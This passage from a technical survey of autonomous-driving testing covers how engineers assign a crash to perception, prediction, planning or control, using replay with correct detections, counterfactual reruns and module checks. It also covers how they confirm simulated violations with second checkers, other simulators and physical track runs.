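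One of the PlanFuzz bugs shows how an engineer might continue from there. Two stationary objects beside the road, both outside the car's lane, made Apollo stop permanently. *Demo*, a short conference paper by Wan, Huai and colleagues, describes replacing every component except planning, after which the car still did not move. In the longer paper, they compared the code that ran during the faulty planning step with the code that ran during a normal one. This narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines of code to 53, including the check for whether the car had enough room to pass. The cause was a fixed safety margin that should have adapted to the situation.

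### Replay on a larger set of collisions

LGSVL's developers ended the project in 2022, and later work has moved to other simulators. Wang and colleagues used CARLA to check the causes that MoDitector had assigned to collisions of the driving software Pylot. For each collision attributed to perception, they reran the scenario and replaced the detected objects with the true ones, starting at the first perception error in the last half second before impact. Averaged over three repetitions, this prevented 49.3 of 55.3 collisions (89.2%). In the remaining collisions, the later modules still failed to act safely, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those modules' position downstream of perception.

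This is stronger evidence about perception than the single real bug in the Apollo study, because the errors came from Pylot's own perception system. It also shows that when perception is wrong just before a crash, correct detections that arrive so late may not be enough to prevent it.

Wang and colleagues used immediate braking as the correct output for planning and control, and this prevented every collision. That result is little evidence of the cause, because immediate braking could also prevent a collision when the car's network had missed a parked van. The same test might therefore lead us to blame planning for a perception failure. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by never replacing the planner.

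The perfect score is also surprising. If a car starts braking at 8 metres per second squared half a second before it would hit a stationary obstacle, it avoids the obstacle only if it was travelling at 8 metres per second or less. But two of the four test scenarios involved joining or leaving a highway. Perhaps the speeds were low, or the other vehicles moved out of the way in time.

### Systems without a separate perception output

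Ground-truth replay requires a point in the software where engineers can replace the detections with correct positions from the simulator. Many newer driving models are end-to-end, meaning a single trained model turns camera images into a planned path. Such a model may never produce a list of objects, so there would be no detections to replace. Shaw and colleagues limited their survey to modular systems partly because many debugging methods need access to the individual modules.

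Engineers can still change the scene, as the TaxiNet researchers did with the shadow, or change the car's movement. Gao and colleagues took turns that driving models normally completed and rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. Between a fifth and a third of the turns then failed, depending on the model, but only for rotations in one direction. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. The experiment shows that these models are sensitive to heading errors at junctions, but it doesn't show whether they misjudge the road or choose a bad path along it.

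Engineers can't rerun a real incident if they have only a recording of it and can't reconstruct it in a simulator. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a tool for this situation that uses language models to analyse the recordings of autonomous heavy vehicles and rank the likely causes. Without a rerun, however, engineers can't test whether correcting the highest-ranked cause would have prevented the incident.

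## Where replay assigns blame wrongly, and checks on single modules

Ground-truth replay clearly shows which component is at fault when a crash has one cause and recurs reliably. But many crashes have several causes or recur only sometimes, and an engineer who trusts a single replay of such a crash may repair the wrong component.

### Two faults that each cause the crash

Suppose a car's network fails to detect a parked van, and the car's brakes are also too weak to stop it in time. If an engineer replays the crash with correct detections, the car brakes but still hits the van. If the engineer repairs only the brakes, the car hits the van without braking. Neither correction prevents the crash by itself, so testing the components one at a time would suggest that both are sound.

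Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, describe a real case in Autoware, an open-source driving system that combines camera and LiDAR data. One of its LiDAR detectors sometimes missed traffic cones, and a later module that validates detections wrongly discarded cones that the detector had found. Correcting the detector alone does not help because the later module still deletes the cone, and correcting the later module alone does not help because it receives no cone to keep. In a road test, the car missed a 70-centimetre cone 10 metres ahead, but perceived it once the researchers corrected the output of both modules.

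Their 2025 method, IRCA, looks for such combinations. It corrects the first half of a chain of modules and checks whether the object is still missing at the end. If it is, the second half contains a fault. IRCA then examines the output of the first half separately, before later modules can alter it, so that one fault cannot hide another. It repeats both steps on shorter and shorter pieces of the chain.

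On seven groups of real Autoware faults, IRCA found 95% of the faulty modules on a route through the software, and 96% of the modules it named were faulty. The tool that Wan and colleagues built for Apollo found 56% in the same tests. When the researchers inserted two faults at once, IRCA found 90% and the Apollo tool found 43%, because the Apollo tool stops at the first cause and so can find at most one of the two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Apollo tool, because its designers meant it to compare whole components such as perception and control, not modules within perception.

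### Two faults that cause the crash only together

In this invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. Its network recognizes an obstacle at 14 metres instead of 30, and its planner delays braking by half a second. The car therefore starts braking 9 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 3 metres per second.

With correct detections, braking starts at 25 metres and the car stops in time, so the engineer blames perception. With a planner that brakes immediately, braking starts at 14 metres and the car also stops in time, so an engineer who tested the planner first would blame the planner. Both results are correct because the crash happened only when both faults were present, so an engineer who stopped after the first test that prevented the crash would miss the other fault.

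IRCA has this weakness too. Autoware sends sensor data through several detectors in parallel and merges the results. In one failure, one LiDAR detector missed a cyclist next to a car, and another merged the cyclist and the car into a single object. IRCA corrects the shortest detection route first and, if that makes the merged result correct, discards the other routes. It therefore reports only one of the two faulty detectors.

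The researchers' main score allows for this by comparing IRCA's answer with whichever route it matches best. When they counted the faulty modules on all routes, IRCA's F1 score for the combined camera and LiDAR system fell from 97% to 78%. Some of their cases seem to involve faults that must combine to cause a failure, because if correcting either of two routes removes the failure, both routes had to fail. However, the researchers write that they have not yet seen such faults.

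A complete answer would require testing every combination of corrections. Four components have 15 combinations, but the ten perception modules in Autoware's largest configuration have 1,023. At about a minute and a half per rerun, as in IRCA's tests, testing them all would take more than a day for a single failure.

### Reruns that differ by chance

In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often crashes recur when a scenario is rerun with nothing changed. They ran 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators on Apollo, and 658 ended in a collision. They repeated each scenario nine times. Each repetition reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) occurred every time.

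Apollo's planner always produced the same plan from the same input. But Apollo's modules run in parallel, so a message may arrive slightly earlier or later when a run is repeated, which changes the planner's input. On average, only about 0.5% of the plans in a repeated run matched the original exactly.

If correct detections had no effect at all on these collisions, a single replay would still pass in 9% to 14% of cases, and an engineer would wrongly blame perception each time. One unchanged rerun beforehand reduces this risk but does not remove it. A simple rule for repeated runs is:

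1. Leave the original run out of the count. It is in the sample because it crashed, so including it would exaggerate how often the scenario fails.
2. Run the unchanged scenario five times, and run it five times with correct detections.
3. Conclude that the detections mattered only if the corrected runs contain at least four fewer crashes.

If correct detections made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance at most about 2.4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups. The rule is too weak for rare crashes. In one of the Apollo scenarios, the car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs, so five unchanged runs would contain only one crash on average. With 25 runs of each kind, the expected result would be five crashes against none, which gives about the same level of confidence.

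DeFT avoids the problem by reconstructing the planner's inputs from recorded messages and running the planner alone. It reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions every time, so engineers can use it to check whether a code change removes that plan. It cannot show whether the car would have avoided the crash, because the recorded inputs stay the same when the plan changes.

### Correct detections that contain too much or too little

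A replay should leave out hidden objects, so it needs a rule for when an object becomes visible. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* describes a testing tool, Sim-ATAV, whose requirements use a separate condition W(i, s), meaning that object i is physically visible to sensor s. One requires a sensor to detect an object within a set time after W becomes true, unless the object disappears from view again. Engineers could use the same condition to filter the list of objects in a replay.

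Whether the engineer blames the network can depend on how "visible" is defined. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van in front of a car that needs 10 metres to stop. The child's arm is in view at 11 metres, and the whole body at 9. If the child counts as visible once the arm is in view, the car in the replay stops a metre short of the child, and the engineer blames the network for detecting the child late. If the whole body must be in view, the car hits the child even with correct detections.

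Correcting the object list may also leave false information in the system. In simulation, Autoware stopped before an uphill ramp that it treated as an obstacle. IRCA found that object recognition was not the cause. Further analysis showed that the planner was also receiving unfiltered LiDAR points through a second channel, and Autoware's developers confirmed the problem. An engineer who had corrected only the object list would have seen the car stop again and looked for a bad planning decision, when the planner was reacting to false data. Before a replay, engineers therefore need to find every channel that carries sensor data to the planner.

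### Crashes that no planner could avoid

When a car crashes despite correct detections, the planner may be at fault, or the crash may have been unavoidable. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, devised a test to separate the two. It returns the simulation to two seconds before the collision, a figure based on human reaction times, and tries to find an escape in two ways:

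1. It reruns the ending up to 100 times with different planner settings. In the experiment there were three settings, one for deceleration and two for how wide an area in front of the car the planner watches.
2. If every attempt fails, it replaces the planner with a safety policy. At each step, this policy samples 30 random actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated chance of a collision. A neural network supplies the estimates.

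The other vehicles are also simulated again rather than repeating their recorded movements, so they can respond to the new behaviour. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), a more recent example of counterfactual simulation, instead keeps the other vehicle on a predetermined path.

Nishiyama and colleagues tested a simple planner at an intersection, running 15,000 simulations for each row of the table. In the "right turn" scene, an oncoming car turns across the tested car's path. In the "crossing" scene, another car comes from the side.

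| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only with the safety policy | No escape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Similar to each other | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Right turn | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing | Similar to each other | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The test found no escape in 134 of the 511 collisions (26%). In some of these, another car had left its lane and driven straight at the tested car. Others may have had an escape that neither method found, since 100 attempts cannot cover every setting and the safety policy relies on estimates.

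The two-second limit also affects the result. A car travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres to stop. Two seconds before it hits a stationary obstacle, it is 50 metres away, so braking cannot prevent the crash. Braking one second earlier, at 75 metres, would have prevented it. A crash classed as "unavoidable" is therefore unavoidable only from the chosen moment, and the planner may have made its mistake before then.

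Engineers can't always tell what to change, even when a crash was avoidable. In one case, the planner braked for a car that had stopped at a corner, then accelerated into the car because the area the planner was monitoring had become too narrow. A wider area would have prevented this collision, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could change the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

### Networks that turn images directly into driving

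Some end-to-end models output detections alongside the planned path, but correcting the detections does not change the path if it does not depend on them. Engineers could correct the path instead, but the path is a driving decision, so correcting it may prevent a crash even if the crash began with a failure to recognize an obstacle. Preventing the crash therefore does not show whether perception or planning was at fault.

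Changing the scene requires no access to the model's internals. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs an accident in a simulator and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it. In one example, a driving system called LAV stopped for no good reason inside a roundabout. LAV is not fully end-to-end, but one of its networks maps a camera image directly to the probability that the car should brake. When the researchers removed a red truck from the scene, the car drove on. The truck had therefore triggered the stop, probably because it partly resembled a red traffic light, though removing it cannot confirm that explanation.

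The other available approach, changing the car's heading or planned path as Gao and colleagues did, cannot separate perception from planning either. The methods for comparing modules in the rest of this section do not solve this problem, and the MoDitector paper explicitly limits its tool to systems with separate modules.

### Blame depends on a standard

The braking threshold was a second cause of the roundabout stop. LAV brakes when the network's probability exceeds 0.1, and the probability was around 0.2 with the truck in view. When Feng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, the car drove through the roundabout with the truck still there.

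Engineers could blame the unnecessary braking on an inaccurate network or on a fragile braking rule that stops the car at a probability of only 0.2. ROCAS identifies the threshold as the cause because it searches the software's settings. A replay with the correct probability would identify the network instead. The higher threshold might also make the car ignore a real red light to which the network gives a probability of 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show whether engineers should change the network or the braking rule.

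To settle such a dispute, engineers have to decide how much perception error to allow and how much the rest of the car must tolerate. A perception contract states such a limit. Without one, engineers can at least measure how much error the system tolerates. Before building MoDitector, Wang and colleagues (a different team from IRCA's) took 100 normal runs of the driving software Pylot and disturbed the output of one module at a time. For perception, they randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes around detected objects. The table shows the share of runs that then failed, averaged over three repetitions.

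| Disturbed output | Small error | Medium error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: boxes, by up to 10%, 20% or 50% | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction: paths, by up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 metre | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning: path, by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 metres | 3% | 15% | 31% |

The paper reports an average of 6% for medium perception errors, but its three repetitions (3%, 1% and 9%) average 4%. By either figure, most perception errors were harmless, so finding one before a crash does not prove that it caused the crash. But the experiment used random errors and did not delete any objects. Pylot may tolerate missed objects or badly timed errors much less well.

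### Checking each module against its own input

Instead of testing which correction prevents a crash, engineers can check which modules did their own job badly. MoDitector does this to find collisions with a single faulty module. To avoid blaming a module for errors it received from others, it judges most modules relative to their input:

- **Perception:** it compares detected boxes with the true ones.
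- **Prediction:** it compares each predicted path with the object's true path, after shifting the true path by perception's position error. If perception places a car a metre too far left and prediction continues correctly from there, prediction has made no error.
- **Planning:** it checks whether the planned path hits any object where perception and prediction expect that object to be.
- **Control:** it compares the car's actual position and speed with the plan.

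The paper's definition requires the other modules to work correctly throughout the run, but the tool checks only the last half second before the collision. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and first recognizes an obstacle 6 metres away, too late to stop. Its detections are correct in the last half second, but every possible plan still ends in a collision, so the tool would attribute the crash to planning.

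The perception measure's formula is also flawed as printed. For each detected object, it multiplies the overlap between the detected and true boxes by (D − d)/D, where d is the object's distance and D is the maximum range. It then averages the results, subtracts the average from 1, and counts anything above 0.5 as an error. A single, perfectly detected object at 60% of the maximum range therefore scores 0.6, which counts as an error. The average also covers only detected objects, so a pedestrian whom perception misses may not raise the score. The tool's code may handle these cases differently, but engineers who reuse the formula should correct it.

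Many collisions could not be attributed to a single module under this definition, including 47 of the 98 that the existing tool AVFuzzer found and 190 of the 265 that another tool, BehAVExplor, found. The next table gives MoDitector's average results over three repetitions and the share of collisions that did not recur when the researchers corrected the module's output.

| Module | MoDitector | Best of three other methods | Prevented by correction |
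|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 89% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that prediction, planning and perception are less robust than control. The counts are weak evidence for ranking those three against each other, because they depend on the error limits. Prediction counts as faulty when its distance-weighted error exceeds 0.1 metres, although random errors up to that size caused almost no failures in the earlier experiment. A looser limit would assign fewer collisions to prediction and might assign more to other modules, because MoDitector discards a collision if a second module also exceeds its limit.

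### What each method needs and what it can show

Sim-ATAV assigns blame through a requirement that links perception to the behavior of the whole car. A run violates it if a sensor misses or badly misplaces a visible object for a certain time and the car hits that object shortly afterwards. The paper warns that a violation suggests a correlation and does not necessarily show that the sensor fault caused the crash.

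Its results suggest that the combined requirement may do little to separate collisions caused by perception from those that were hard to avoid anyway. Of 195 simulations of a pedestrian crossing the road, 67 ended in a collision and 67 violated the requirement. A run can violate it only by ending in a collision, so these must be the same 67 runs. Perception may have caused all of the collisions, but some were probably hard to avoid in any case. The fastest cars travelled at 30 metres per second and were 1.4 seconds, or 42 metres, away when the pedestrian was directly in front of them. A car that starts braking then at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop.

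| Method | What it needs | What it names | Evidence of accuracy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-ATAV | One run, with true positions and visibility | Collisions soon after a sensor error | Flagged all 67 collisions in one test | Shows timing, not cause |
| ROCAS | Recorded positions, a simulator and many reruns | An object in the scene and a software setting | Case studies in which changing either one prevents the accident | Cannot name a fault that no setting controls |
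| IRCA | A map of the modules, their correct outputs and about three reruns | Faulty modules within perception | F1 of 95% on real faults and 89% with two inserted faults | May report only one of several faulty routes |
| MoDitector | One run, with true positions and every module's output | A single faulty module | Correction prevented 89% of the collisions it assigned to perception | Leaves out collisions in which several modules erred |

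ROCAS narrows its search by comparing the accident with the run in which the changed scene prevented it. It looks for the first module whose messages differ between the two runs and then tries only that module's settings, which helps because Apollo has more than 1,100 settings. But if a network misses a pedestrian because of gaps in its training data, changing a setting may prevent the crash without repairing the network.

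Checks like those in Sim-ATAV and MoDitector work on a recorded run, so engineers can apply them to every confirmed violation and rerun only the cases that remain unclear. The number of reruns this avoids depends on how often a single module is at fault. Further tests would still be needed for 72% of BehAVExplor's collisions.

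## Confirming a counterexample outside the search loop

Assigning blame for a violation makes sense only if the violation really happened. If a learned checker reported it, engineers have to confirm it with a test that the search did not use.

### Why the search cannot confirm its own report

Running the same checker on the same recording gives the same answer. Rerunning the scenario adds little, because it recreates the low sun that caused the network's error. The falsifier also picked this scenario out of thousands for its low score, and a large negative error in that score makes a scenario more likely to be picked.

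A second measurement avoids this bias if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the earlier example in which the checker's errors varied as much as the true margins, scenarios with a score of −1 metre were safe by 4.5 metres on average. An equally noisy but independent second measurement of these scenarios would also average 4.5 metres. It would report a violation in only about 11% of them, whereas the first checker reported one in all of them.

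The second measurement loses this advantage if the search also uses it. A falsifier that minimizes the sum of two checkers' scores looks for scenarios in which both are wrong, so engineers need a third test to confirm what it finds.

### Five tests compared

| Test | Cost | What it shares with the original test | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second learned checker | Seconds of computing per report | The recording, and often similar training images | A mistake that only the first network makes |
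| Rule-based judge | Almost nothing per report, once someone has written the rules | The recorded positions and the idea behind the requirement | Any checker error about something the simulator records |
| Second simulator | Several more simulations per report | The scenario's description and the car's software | A failure that depends on one simulator's images or physics |
| Human review | About a minute per report | The images | Obvious misdetections and impossible scenes |
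| Physical test | Two to three hours of work per run | The car's software and the scenario's parameters | The claim that the real car always fails in this scenario |

A rule-based judge can show that a simulated car stopped in time, but not that a real car would have. A physical test is better evidence about the real car, but if the car passes, engineers still don't know whether the original report was spurious.

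### A second learned checker

The value of a second network depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. In the earlier example of a million random scenarios, the checker raised a false alarm on 1% of safe runs and caught 90% of real violations, producing 9,990 false reports and 900 real ones. Suppose the engineers run a second, equally accurate checker on these reports and keep only those that both checkers flag as violations. If r is the correlation between the two checkers' errors, the second repeats a false alarm with probability 0.01 + 0.99r and a correct detection with probability 0.9 + 0.1r.

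| Correlation r | False reports kept | Real reports kept | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second checker | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0 | 100 | 810 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 1,089 | 819 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 3,067 | 837 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5,045 | 855 | 14% |
| 1 | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |

A second checker whose errors are independent of the first's removes 99% of the false reports. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.3, nearly four in five of the reports on which they agree are false, even though each checker is right about 99% of safe runs. If the second checker uses the same network as the first, the correlation is 1 and it removes no false reports.

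To estimate the correlation, engineers can run the second checker on reports known to be spurious. If it confirms 31 out of 100, r is about 0.3. These reports should come from the search they intend to use, because a search changes the mix of errors. Suppose glare fools both networks but causes only a fifth of the first checker's false alarms on random scenarios. The second checker correctly rejects the rest, so it looks useful. If a guided search then concentrates on glare and returns 50 false reports, the second checker confirms all 50.

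Giving the checker a different kind of input probably helps more than giving it a different network. A checker that measures the gap with a roadside laser scanner will also make mistakes, but it is less likely than a camera-based checker to make them because of low sun.

### A rule-based judge

When the simulator records every position, engineers can write a second set of rules that uses no network. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example. Its tool alters ordinary traffic scenes so that another vehicle threatens the car under test, for instance by cutting in. An STL specification describes the threat and a safe response. Each clause has a role type that determines which vehicle the clause may change and which vehicles it may only read. Without this restriction, the tool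 could satisfy the clause "the car avoids a collision" by moving the threatening vehicle away.

A monitor evaluates the specification and accepts or rejects each generated scenario. The researchers also wrote separate judges, sharing no code with the specification, to check that the threat occurs, that the car's response avoids a collision, and that the threatening vehicle stays on the road and hits nobody else. The table shows the results of 400 attempts.

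| | Judges accept | Judges reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor accepts** | 203 | 1 |
| **Monitor rejects** | 81 | 115 |

The monitor's acceptances were very reliable, since the judges also accepted 203 of the 204 scenarios it accepted. Its rejections were much less reliable, since it rejected 81 of the 284 scenarios that the judges accepted (29%). We know one reason for such rejections in some other scenarios. A language model had drafted the specification for these, and the draft required the threatening vehicle to stay within the tested car's road corridor, which a vehicle crossing a junction cannot do.

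For comparison, the researchers ran a search that minimized a hand-weighted sum of terms and had no acceptance check. The judges rejected 43% of its outputs. Some of these probably came from runs that never got close to a valid scenario, but a tool without a separate check returns those outputs too.

The result of 203 out of 204 does not carry over to learned predicates, because both the monitor and the judges used exact positions, without a perception network. Acceptance also means only that a scenario is dangerous and has a safe way out, not that any car violated a requirement. The two sets of rules are also less independent than their separate code suggests because, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, the judges share the specification's intent. For example, both exempt collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, and 14 of the 284 valid scenarios needed this exemption.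 If the exemption is a bad rule, comparing the monitor with the judges would not reveal it.

One of the researchers' extra checks depends less on the search. The tool had calculated the car's safe response with full knowledge of what the other vehicle would do, which no driver has. The researchers therefore replaced this response with plain braking in the lane, starting only once the threat was observable. Braking avoided the collision in all 284 scenarios and never required more than a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

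### A second simulator

A car may leave its lane in one simulator because of how that simulator draws the road or models the tyres. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators and reported a failure only if the two agreed. The combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone. They judged these predictions against a third simulator, a detailed copy of a 1:16-scale electric car, so the result doesn't show directly how well the method predicts failures of a real car.

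In that method, each search used only one simulator, and the comparison came afterwards. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use two simulators during the search. Their tool, MultiSim, runs every road in both and favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane's centre in both, by similar distances. A third simulator, not used in the search, then reruns a sample of the failures five times each. A failure is confirmed only if the car leaves its lane all five times.

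Averaged over three lane-keeping networks, the held-out simulators confirmed 70% of MultiSim's failures, 65% of those from the 2023 method and 47% of those from single-simulator searches. The last figure is not comparable with the other two, because a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in both remaining simulators, while the others had to recur in only one. If each simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, both would confirm 49%, so the stricter test alone could explain the difference.

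The averages also combine very different rates for different networks. For the network DAVE-2, the third simulator, Udacity, confirmed 99% of the failures that MultiSim found with the simulators BeamNG and Donkey. For another network, TCP, it confirmed only 25% of the failures found with the same pair. An engineer therefore can't assume that one network's confirmation rate applies to another.

Two simulators may also be wrong in the same way. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, while BeamNG models how its parts deform. Agreement between Udacity and BeamNG is therefore probably stronger evidence than agreement between Udacity and Donkey. All three networks had also learned from images from all three simulators, including the third, which the search had not used.

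Requiring five failures out of five removes most chance results but also rejects many real weaknesses. A car that leaves its lane in 80% of runs on a certain road has only a 33% chance of failing all five times. Sorokin and colleagues spent a little over 25 hours validating more than 6,000 failures, compared with about 1,395 hours on the searches.

The checker in these experiments measured the car's position directly. If both simulators used a learned checker, their results could agree because the checker made the same mistake twice, for example by misreading a shadow that both simulators draw. Each simulator's result should therefore come from its own record of positions.

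### A hesitating pedestrian on a real track

Fremont and colleagues tested simulated failures with a real car on a track. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, stopped in the road and then walked on. The search varied when the dummy started, how far it walked before stopping and how long it hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

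About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases violated this requirement. The researchers chose two of these unsafe cases (F1 and F2), three safe ones with unsafe neighbours (M1 to M3) and two safe ones whose neighbours were also safe (S1 and S2). They repeated each several times on the track, for 23 runs in total.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Violations on the track | Smallest distances on the track |
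|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 m |

The car violated the requirement in 5 of the 8 track runs of unsafe cases (62.5%) and met it in 14 of the 15 track runs of safe cases (93.3%). Both unsafe cases failed at least once, as did one of the five safe cases. Even if the eight unsafe runs were independent, they are so few that the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 24% to 91%.

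The distances between centres don't measure how serious a violation was. In the only collision, the centres of the car and the dummy came within 2.06 metres, but in another run they came within 1.58 metres and the car didn't touch the dummy. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is 0.95 metres from it, so a pedestrian standing safely beside the car can be closer to its centre than one hit by the front bumper.

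The researchers then looked at what Apollo, the car's driving software, had perceived and planned in the six violations. They attributed one to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the prediction failure, it expected the pedestrian to walk around the car. In the planning failures, it alternated between letting the pedestrian cross and going first. Fremont and colleagues call these causes hypothesized, because they examined recordings and did not rerun the events with a corrected component. The version of Apollo dates from January 2019, so the mix of causes is weak evidence about current software.

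Eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half a day on about 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run. Testing 50 reports three times each would take this team about three and a half days, even if all 50 used the same setup. The simulations had found further violations when the pedestrian started late, but the researchers left these out because the equipment made them harder to reproduce on the track.

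### Why a failure may not transfer

In three runs of the unsafe cases, the real car kept its distance. The original reports were still not spurious in this experiment. The checker read the distance from the simulator, so the simulated car did come too close.

Fremont and colleagues list several other possible reasons. The real car may have started from a slightly different place because of GPS error. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one, and the software ran on different computers, which changed its timing. To compare the simulator and the track more closely, the researchers entered measurements from four track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five times. The largest gap between the simulated and real paths was 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations.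 In one case the simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not fully model a slight slope.

Chance alone could also explain the three safe runs. If the real car fails in 62.5% of runs, it passes a single run 37.5% of the time and three runs in a row about 5% of the time. One safe track run is therefore weak evidence against a report.

Re-evaluating the original recording as described earlier shows whether the checker was right about that run, regardless of the track result. If the report is spurious, there is no reason to book the track. Track runs also need a separate measurement of distance, as Fremont and colleagues had, because the learned checker may repeat its mistake on them.

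### Rendered car interiors rebuilt in a real car

A physical check is easier when nothing has to move, as in Sorokin and Friedl's test of in-car scene understanding, mentioned earlier. They rebuilt 53 rendered interiors in a real vehicle with three volunteers, a doll for the baby and real luggage, which took up to six hours. Three people who had not worked on the tool compared a photograph of each rebuilt interior with its rendering and decided by majority vote that the two showed the same scene in all 53 cases.

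ISU-Flash, a BMW prototype, then answered questions about 12 features, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt, in both versions of each scene. Its answers were both right or both wrong for 89% of the features. For the other 11%, it was right on only one version, even though people saw no difference in content. It had particular trouble with luggage partly hidden behind the seats and with a dark belt on a black shirt. Human review can confirm that two images show the same scene, but not that a network will give the same result for both.

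The 89% agreement doesn't establish Sorokin and Friedl's conclusion that failures found in simulation largely transfer to the real car, because it includes features that the system got right both times. Checking 12 features in 53 scenes gives 636 comparisons, of which about 70 are disagreements. Suppose the system had made 60 mistakes on the rendered images, and in the real car it had made none of those but 10 new ones. The agreement would still be 89%, although no failure had transferred. The useful figure would be the share of mistakes on rendered images that recur on the photographs.

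Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. When the researchers repeated identical inputs, the system was consistent over 90% of the time. They reduced the inconsistency by showing the system each image three times and using the most common answer.

### Artefacts in generated images and video

A generative model can make a rendered scene look more like a photograph, but it may also change what the scene contains. In preliminary experiments, Sorokin and Friedl found that such models moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera from the front to the side. They left these models out of their tool because the changes interfered with judging failures.

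Such a change can create a spurious report. Suppose the scene's parameters specify that the driver is wearing a seat belt, but the model moves an arm so that it hides the belt. The system under test reports no visible belt, which matches the image, but the checker compares this output with the parameters and reports a failure. The same problem occurs when a generated 5 turns into a 6.

Sorokin and Friedl had more success with neural style transfer, an older technique that changes colours and textures. It raised the agreement between simulated and real images by 2.6%. They suggest that objects that were hard to recognize in the real photographs became so in the altered renderings too. If so, part of the gain came from making the system fail on both versions, which may be realistic but doesn't make the system more accurate.

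Generated driving video adds the risk that an artefact develops over time. A parked car might slowly widen until it reaches into the lane, and the tested car might brake hard for it. If the video model stores no positions, engineers can't re-evaluate the recording, but they can generate the same scene again with different random seeds. If a random artefact of this kind appears in 10% of videos, the chance of seeing it in at least four of five new versions is about 0.05%, so a failure that recurs that often needs another explanation.

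The explanation may still be an artefact, because a model that always draws distant cyclists badly will do so with every seed. To detect this, engineers can run the same movements through a different renderer. *RECAST* did this and found that outcomes varied with the rendering method. Engineers can also ask someone to describe the video without knowing the scene's parameters or the checker's verdict. If that person sees a car sticking out into the lane, but the scene description contains only a car parked at the kerb, the generator is at fault, even if the tested car and the checker both reacted correctly to the video.

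## Building the checker's error rate into the result

Confirming every reported violation separately takes a lot of work. A tool can reduce this work by measuring how large its checker's errors usually are and reporting a violation only when the score is further below zero than an error of that size could explain.

### A verdict with a third value

The tool needs a margin q, in the same units as the robustness value. It reports a violation if the checker's value ρ̂ is below −q, a pass if ρ̂ is above q, and "undecided" otherwise. For the 5-metre requirement with q = 2 metres, any ρ̂ from −2 to 2 metres is undecided.

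| Estimated closest gap | ρ̂ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −4 | Violation |
| 4 m | −1 | Undecided |
| 6 m | +1 | Undecided |
| 9 m | +4 | Pass |

If the checker's error on a trace is at most q, a definite verdict on that trace is correct. For example, an error of 2 metres cannot give a safe run a score of −4.

*RobTL* (2022), which presents a temporal logic for cyber-physical systems, applies the same idea to single conditions. A condition is "unknown" if its threshold lies inside the confidence interval of the measured quantity, and truth tables determine the value of the whole formula when some conditions are unknown. A formula joined by "and" is false if any part is false, so a car that definitely comes too close in one frame violates the requirement even if the other frames are unknown.

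Engineers can send the undecided runs to a slower, more accurate test. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) does this for car design. An evolutionary search tries thousands of designs, and a trained model predicts in milliseconds how severely each would injure a pedestrian's leg. The prediction's error interval shows which designs are close to a safety limit and need a full simulation, which takes hours.

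### Setting the margin from labelled traces

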